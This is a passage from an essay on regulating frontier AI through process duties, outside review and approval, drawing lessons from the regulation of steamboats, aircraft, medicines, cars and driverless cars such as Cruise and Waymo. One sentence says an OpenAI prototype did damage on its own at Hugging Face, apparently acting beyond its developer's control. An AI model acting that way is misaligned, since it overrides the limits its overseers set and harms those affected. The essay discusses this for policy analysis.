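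**Outside review** can catch some of this if the reviewers talk to staff and compare the plan with the company's records. But if the company pays the reviewers, the regulator has to check them too. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted that agencies tend to combine process duties with rules on specific dangers, and must consider whether they can enforce them through audits and inspections. The Department of Agriculture, for example, also set limits on salmonella and E. coli in meat.

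Officials could review plans before companies use them. Canada approved seafood companies' plans in advance, while the United States, which had fewer resources for the job, did not. Coglianese and Lazer thought early involvement was more useful when an agency couldn't say in advance what made a plan acceptable, as is the case with frontier AI. Early review is also practical because there are so few frontier AI companies. Officials could comment on plans without having to approve them, so Alder could improve a safeguard without waiting for permission.

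A company could still write a clear and honest but terrible plan, so a regulator needs some power to judge whether plans are adequate. Legislators could limit that power to gross failures. Suppose officials can estimate what share of determined attackers a filter stops, but their estimate may be too high or too low by up to 20 percentage points. If the law requires filters to stop 80 percent, officials might reject one that really stops 95 percent and accept one that stops 65 percent. If they can act only when their estimate is below 40 percent, they will never punish a company whose filter really stops 60 percent or more, and they will always catch one whose filter stops less than 20 percent.

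The drawback of punishing only gross failures is that a filter that stops 60 percent of attackers would be legal, even if the other 40 percent could cause a catastrophe. Officials would also need a rough estimate of the risk, which they don't have for loss of control. They could punish a developer that ignored that risk altogether, but they would struggle to prove a gross failure if the developer had written a page of guesses and its rivals had done no better.

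## What happened when other technologies were regulated early

Legislators have regulated dangerous technologies before anyone could estimate the risks well. When Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, many of the engineers who ran the boilers did not know why boilers exploded. Congress later regulated aircraft, medicines and cars, and California issued permits for driverless cars before there was an agreed way to test them.

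Accident rates usually fall as a technology matures, whether or not a government regulates it. A fall after a new law is therefore weak evidence that the law worked, unless someone has estimated what would have happened without it.

### Steamboat boilers

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Before Congress passed a safety law, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry. They showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded.

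The Franklin Institute's findings on boiler explosions spread slowly, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The report was available only in the institute's journal and in 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new study that quoted the report at length.

Congress acted after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The law it passed that year required boiler inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the job, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made it easier to sue by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because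 many owners were too poor to pay damages.

The much stronger 1852 law created a federal inspection service with government-paid inspectors. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually crack and leak during the test instead of exploding. The law also capped working pressure, required a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots.

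Langlois and colleagues estimated the number of explosions on the western rivers for each year and divided it by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages their yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1833–1837 | 23 |
| 1839–1843 | 10 |
| 1848–1852 | 8 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 |

Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first law, passed in 1838, after allowing for the existing trend and for the age and crowding of the boats. Without those adjustments, the rate more than halved between the five years before 1838 and the five years after. They found a large effect from the 1852 law. They estimated that if the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, and there were actually 2.2. By 1860 the estimate had fallen to 3.7, compared with an actual rate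 of 2.2, so the law seems partly to have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

They also checked whether the same effect appeared when they assumed a different year for the law. They found nothing for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule one out. For example, most explosions happened while boats were docked, and a new pump that kept water flowing into the boilers during that time had become common shortly before 1852.

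The first results were misleadingly good. A promoter of the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. Estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed about 240 people in 1852 and 10 in 1853, but about 110 in 1854.

#### A safety device that the law kept in use

The 1852 law also required a metal alloy that would melt and let steam escape if a boiler overheated. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard as a way to meet this requirement, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had one, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008). Engineers complained that the alloy melted at the wrong time, and some tied the guards down so they couldn't work. Several boats exploded with guards installed.

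Many inspectors wanted to drop the alloy, and one proposed plugs of pure tin instead. In 1859 Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb told them they could write rules for carrying out the statute but could not ignore part of it. The guards fell out of use in the early 1860s, and Congress allowed tin plugs in 1871. Bernhardt concluded that the Treasury's insistence had delayed the better device by a decade or more. Congress could have avoided the delay by requiring a reliable warning of overheating and leaving the choice of device to the inspectors.

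The inspectors still learned a lot from their work. They published accident statistics every year, and in 1857 these showed that collisions were causing the most deaths. Their pressure tests exposed defective boilers, and buyers began to demand the same test before accepting a new boiler.

Langlois and colleagues suggested that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research than by regulating. That is possible, but they measured only the effect of the laws. The inspection service couldn't prevent every disaster. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana, which was designed for 376 passengers, exploded with about 2,000 returning Union soldiers on board, killing about 1,500 people.

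### Aircraft

The early airlines asked to be regulated. In the mid-1920s they couldn't get liability insurance, the public thought flying was dangerous, and there were few proper airports or marked routes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, thought this was not quite accurate. A committee of experts urged Congress to start legislating even though no first law would be perfect.

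President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch could license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and it had to build navigation aids. The branch issued its first rules on 31 December, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history of the branch's first head. Pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners had until 1 May 1927 to apply for licences. They faced a $500 fine if they missed the deadline, but if they applied in time they could keep working until July while officials considered their applications.

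Officials could start this work without a theory of aviation safety. Doctors could examine pilots' eyesight, and inspectors could fly aircraft before delivery. The branch also lit the routes, and by January 1929 pilots could follow beacons across the whole country at night.

The branch's worst early mistake was secrecy. The act required it to publish the causes of accidents, and at first it did. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how it switched to publishing only statistics, twice a year, when airlines objected. The Secretary of Commerce later admitted to senators that his department had told airlines, but not the victims' families, what caused the crashes. In January 1930 a federal inspection supervisor let an airline dismantle a wreck within a day of a fatal crash because, he said, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

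Congress had told one agency both to promote aviation and to regulate it, and Johnson traces much of the trouble to that conflict. The branch withheld its accident reports, which other airlines could have learned from, until a crash in Kansas on 31 March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. Investigators came to suspect the aircraft's wooden wing, and the branch temporarily barred that type of aircraft from carrying passengers.

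#### Accident rates after 1926

Airline safety figures improved quickly at first. The government calculated for the second half of 1929 that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airlines might die in the 106th year, Time reported. Six months later, it was the 282nd year, according to Time's *1.66% Safer*. But airlines carried so few people that a few crashes could change the figures. From 1933 to 1934, airline accidents fell from 101 to 73 while passenger deaths rose from 8 to 21, according to Time.

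There was no steady improvement for most of the 1930s. Time's *Safety Upstairs* gave these figures:

| Year | Passenger miles flown per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 million |
| 1934 | 11 million |
| 1935 | 21 million |
| 1936 | 10 million |
| 1937 | 12 million |
| 1938 | 22 million |
| 1939 | 82 million |

Airlines flew almost 1.4 billion passenger miles over 17 months without a death before a crash in Virginia killed 21 passengers on 31 August 1940, according to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940).

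The large improvement came 13 years after the act. Congress had created a new aviation agency in 1938, which might explain part of it, but airlines had also bought much better aircraft. Congressional Digest attributes the long decline in fatal accidents to better design, maintenance and navigation. The government paid for many of the navigation aids and set standards for the aircraft, so nobody can neatly separate the effect of enforcement from the other causes. The early rules may have kept some bad pilots from flying, but the accident rates don't show it.

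### Medicines

In 1937 a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and had tested the product's taste but not its safety. No law required safety testing. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

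The 1938 law that followed made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could sell it. The FDA's power to object helped keep thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, mostly in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly asked its distributor for better evidence.

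Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. The proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Congress also ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

#### How the law and the clinical trial developed together

Scientists already knew how to run such an investigation. In 1948 British researchers had published a trial in which they randomly chose which tuberculosis patients received the antibiotic streptomycin. But many doctors still judged drugs by their own experience, and companies often used testimonials in their advertising. After 1962 a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to pay for controlled trials, and in 1970 the FDA specified in detail what counted as a controlled trial.

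*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that drug regulation and science influenced each other. FDA standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method. Cancer researchers outside the agency contributed much to the sequence of drug trials, which starts with small tests of toxicity and moves on to larger tests of whether the drug works. The law made this existing method standard practice and gave companies a reason to improve it.

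Congress also applied the new test to drugs already on sale. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 officials had dealt with about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, so this is perhaps the clearest case of enforcement producing knowledge that the market had not.

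#### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more than they gained from the new law. American companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed most of the fall to the law and found little sign that it had reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective. He estimated the net cost to patients as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

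Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same test. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law made drug research less productive but caused only part of the fall.

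A simple count also treats a useless drug as equal to a cure. Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, and the review of older products suggests there had been many. But counting ineffective drugs doesn't settle Peltzman's point either, because nobody can count the patients who died waiting for a good drug that arrived late or never.

### Whether drug approval is a model for frontier AI

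Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than they are, and the regulator can set testing standards because companies need its approval. A drug company also behaves well because it will soon want approval for its next product. The same would apply to a frontier developer like Alder, which will want to release Alder 6 after Alder 5.

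An AI regulator would lack other conditions that help the FDA. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so doctors can pool results from thousands of people. But a customer can train Alder 5 further or connect it to new tools, and the regulator would then have to decide whether it was still the model it had approved.

Drug reviewers also know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and it happens often enough to count. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^3000). Nobody can run a comparable trial of what terrorists would do with Alder 5. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators use on banks, which can reveal only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, such tests did not include a severe enough fall in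 house prices.

A drug abandoned in development can be stored without hurting anyone, but an unreleased AI model can still be stolen or do damage on its own, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face. Requiring approval before training could address this risk, but the approval system would need tests of a model that doesn't exist yet.

The FDA can also see much of what drug companies do, since trials involve hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians. Even so, it doesn't always get the studies it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the agency approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. A regulator of frontier models would see less of what developers do, because most testing happens inside their own companies.

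Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Frontier models cost so much to train that there may only ever be a few developers, which would make them easier to monitor, and regulators might detect large training runs from the computing power they use. Testing methods could also improve. But the FDA began demanding proof of efficacy 14 years after the streptomycin trial, whereas an AI agency would have to demand proof before anyone had an equivalent way to test for loss of control.

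### Cars

Cars had been on American roads for some 70 years when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. Around 50,000 people were dying in crashes each year, and in his recent book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader had accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. The act let a new federal agency set safety standards and make manufacturers notify owners of defects. The agency later gained the power to make manufacturers repair those defects for free.

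Congress wanted the first car safety standards within months and told the car agency to base them on existing ones. Most of the first standards came from engineering societies and from the government's specifications for the cars it bought. They covered equipment such as seat belts, door locks, and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of piercing the driver's chest. OSHA ran into trouble a few years later by copying existing standards wholesale, but the car agency copied only about 20, and engineers had already tried most of the equipment.

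The agency had much more difficulty when it went beyond existing practice. It generally required 1974-model cars to have an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the interlock, and many owners disconnected it. Even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. In October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, Congress banned the agency from requiring interlocks.

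From 1975, a US standard required new heavy trucks to stop within a short distance without locking their wheels, which in practice meant fitting electronic antilock systems. These often failed on the road, and in 1978 a federal appeals court struck down the main requirements because the agency that set the standard had not shown that the systems were reliable enough. The agency did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until 1995, after it had tested newer systems on working vehicles.

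#### The long dispute over airbags

In 1969, the agency proposed automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags or automatic belts. It issued a rule, lost part of a court case over its test dummies in 1972, and postponed the requirement several times. A new administration cancelled it in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that officials had not given good reasons for doing so. Congress later required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

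By the agency's count, early airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. They inflated with great force because the rules required them to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt in a crash at 30 miles an hour. In 1997 the agency changed its test to allow gentler airbags. It later estimated that frontal airbags had saved about 43,000 lives by 2012, so the delay probably led to far more deaths than the flaw did. However, airbags built to the first proposal might have been more dangerous than those of the 1990s.

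In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that defeats in court pushed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration from writing new standards to ordering recalls. To order a recall, officials have to show that a particular part is defective, not that a new technology will work in every car.

#### How many lives the standards saved

The traffic death rate had already fallen a long way before 1966, and it kept falling afterward. National Safety Council figures reprinted by Langlois and colleagues show 18.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s, 6.0 in 1957, 5.5 in 1967, 3.4 in 1977 and 2.6 in 1987. The rate fell by about 8 percent in the decade before the law took effect and about 38 percent in the decade after. However, the government also cut speed limits to 55 miles an hour in 1974, and roads and emergency medicine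 were improving.

The agency tried to separate these causes by studying one safety feature at a time. Its analysts compared crashes in cars built just before and just after manufacturers added a feature, or compared crashes the feature could affect with crashes it couldn't. In 2015 they estimated that such features had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. This is much better evidence than the overall trend. But it measures the effect of the technology, which isn't the same as the effect of regulation, because manufacturers fitted some features before the law required them.

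In 1975 Peltzman argued that people drove less carefully in safer cars, and that the extra crashes, including those that killed pedestrians, had cancelled out the safety benefit. Later studies generally found that less careful driving offsets only part of the benefit. His argument still matters for AI because a developer that trusts its safety filter may release a more dangerous model.

### Driverless cars

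California passed a law on driverless cars in 2012 and began issuing permits for testing with a safety driver in 2014. In 2018 it added permits for cars with nobody at the wheel, although there was no agreed way to test whether such a car was safe enough. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked companies to certify that their cars could operate safely, show that they could pay $5 million in damages, and report collisions within ten days.

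It also made companies with test permits report every year how often the software handed control back to a person or a person took over for safety reasons. Newspapers used these reports to rank the companies. But a company could improve its score by driving on easier roads, and companies differed over which events to count, so the figures were a poor guide to which cars were safer, and the collision reports proved more useful.

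The California DMV's most important power was to suspend or restrict a permit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen the dragging when the company first showed them the video.

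Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired later found that staff had played it over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging. Cruise paid federal penalties for incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The DMV could act because it had one serious accident and reason to think that the company had not been frank about it, and it did not have to decide how safe a driverless car should be.

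#### The freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV took a narrower action against Waymo in November 2026, banning its cars from state freeways. On 5 November three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Earlier corrections had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones, and the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

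California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. The order covered commercial service and driverless testing, but the cars could still use city streets (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else while it reviewed its performance. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

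Paoletto also reported Waymo's reply that the incident at the construction site had caused no collision or injury. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Passengers who switch to an ordinary taxi because of the ban may therefore be in more danger.

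But an average over all roads doesn't show how the cars behave in a freeway construction zone, where a mistake at high speed could kill several workers. Waymo's cars also run the same software, so they can make the same mistake on the same night, as three of them did on Highway 101. A regulator can reasonably restrict a product that is safer overall than the alternative if it has one dangerous fault and the restriction applies only where that fault matters.

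The regulation of driverless cars is probably the closest of the five histories to frontier AI, because officials acted with no agreed test and learned as the cars were used. But a driverless car fails in public and in one place at a time, and the state can take it off the road. A model whose weights anyone can download can fail out of public view and in many places at once, and the state cannot withdraw it. Even when a model runs on its developer's own servers, a failure may stay hidden for weeks.

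### Comparing the five cases

| | What officials could check at first | Notable mistake | Evidence that enforcement improved safety | What enforcement taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1852 | Whether a boiler withstood extra pressure | Insisting on an unreliable alloy | Good, though the rate was already falling | Which boilers were weak and which accidents killed most people |
| Aircraft, 1926 | Pilots' health and skill, and the condition of aircraft | Keeping the causes of crashes secret | Weak for the first 12 years | Why aircraft crashed, once officials published it |
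| Medicines, 1962 | Results of controlled trials | Probably delaying some useful drugs | Mixed | That many older drugs did not work |
| Cars, 1966 | Whether a car met existing specifications | Interlocks and early antilock brakes | Good for particular features | How well each feature worked in real crashes |
| Driverless cars, 2014 | Insurance and accident reports | Collecting a poor measure of safety | None yet that isolates the permits | How often the cars crash |

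Three of the mistakes happened because officials required devices that worked in principle but had not yet worked for long in ordinary use: steamboat alloys, seat-belt interlocks and truck antilock brakes. Users disabled the device in two of these cases. By contrast, the 1852 pressure test and most of the first car standards relied on methods that engineers already trusted. The 1838 steamboat law failed for a different reason, because it required inspectors to certify that boilers were safe but didn't give them a test.

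Enforcement produced knowledge in all five cases, but only when officials collected the right information and published it. The early aviation regulator had accident reports and hid them, while the DMV published a measure that meant little. So legislators can't assume that creating an agency is enough for it to learn.

These laws also came later in each technology's life than "early" suggests. Commercial steamboats had operated since 1807, 45 years before the law that worked, and the Wright brothers first flew 23 years before the Air Commerce Act. Only California's permits for driverless cars came before the product was on sale, so the first four cases are weak evidence about regulating something as new as frontier AI.

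#### The selection problem

People remember these histories partly because they went notably well or badly. Writers who favour regulation cite seat belts and thalidomide. Writers who oppose it cite an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first carrying a red flag. Few people write about permit schemes that cost little and changed little, or about technologies that legislators considered regulating but left alone without disaster. If most early rules had small effects, the famous cases would not show it.

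The timing of laws creates a further bias. Congress usually acts after an unusually terrible accident, and a more ordinary year tends to follow a bad one. Suppose a technology kills 100 people in a typical year and 240 in a bad one. A law that Congress passes after the bad year will seem to have cut deaths by more than half, even if it does nothing.

A fairer study would start with a list of technologies at the same age, chosen without regard to how they turned out. It would record when governments gained each power over them, then compare the results. Researchers could also compare places that regulated the same technology at different times, as Bennear did with factories that had to plan how to reduce pollution. That will be hard for frontier AI because the same few developers offer the same models in California, New York and Illinois, even though the states have different laws with different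 starting dates.
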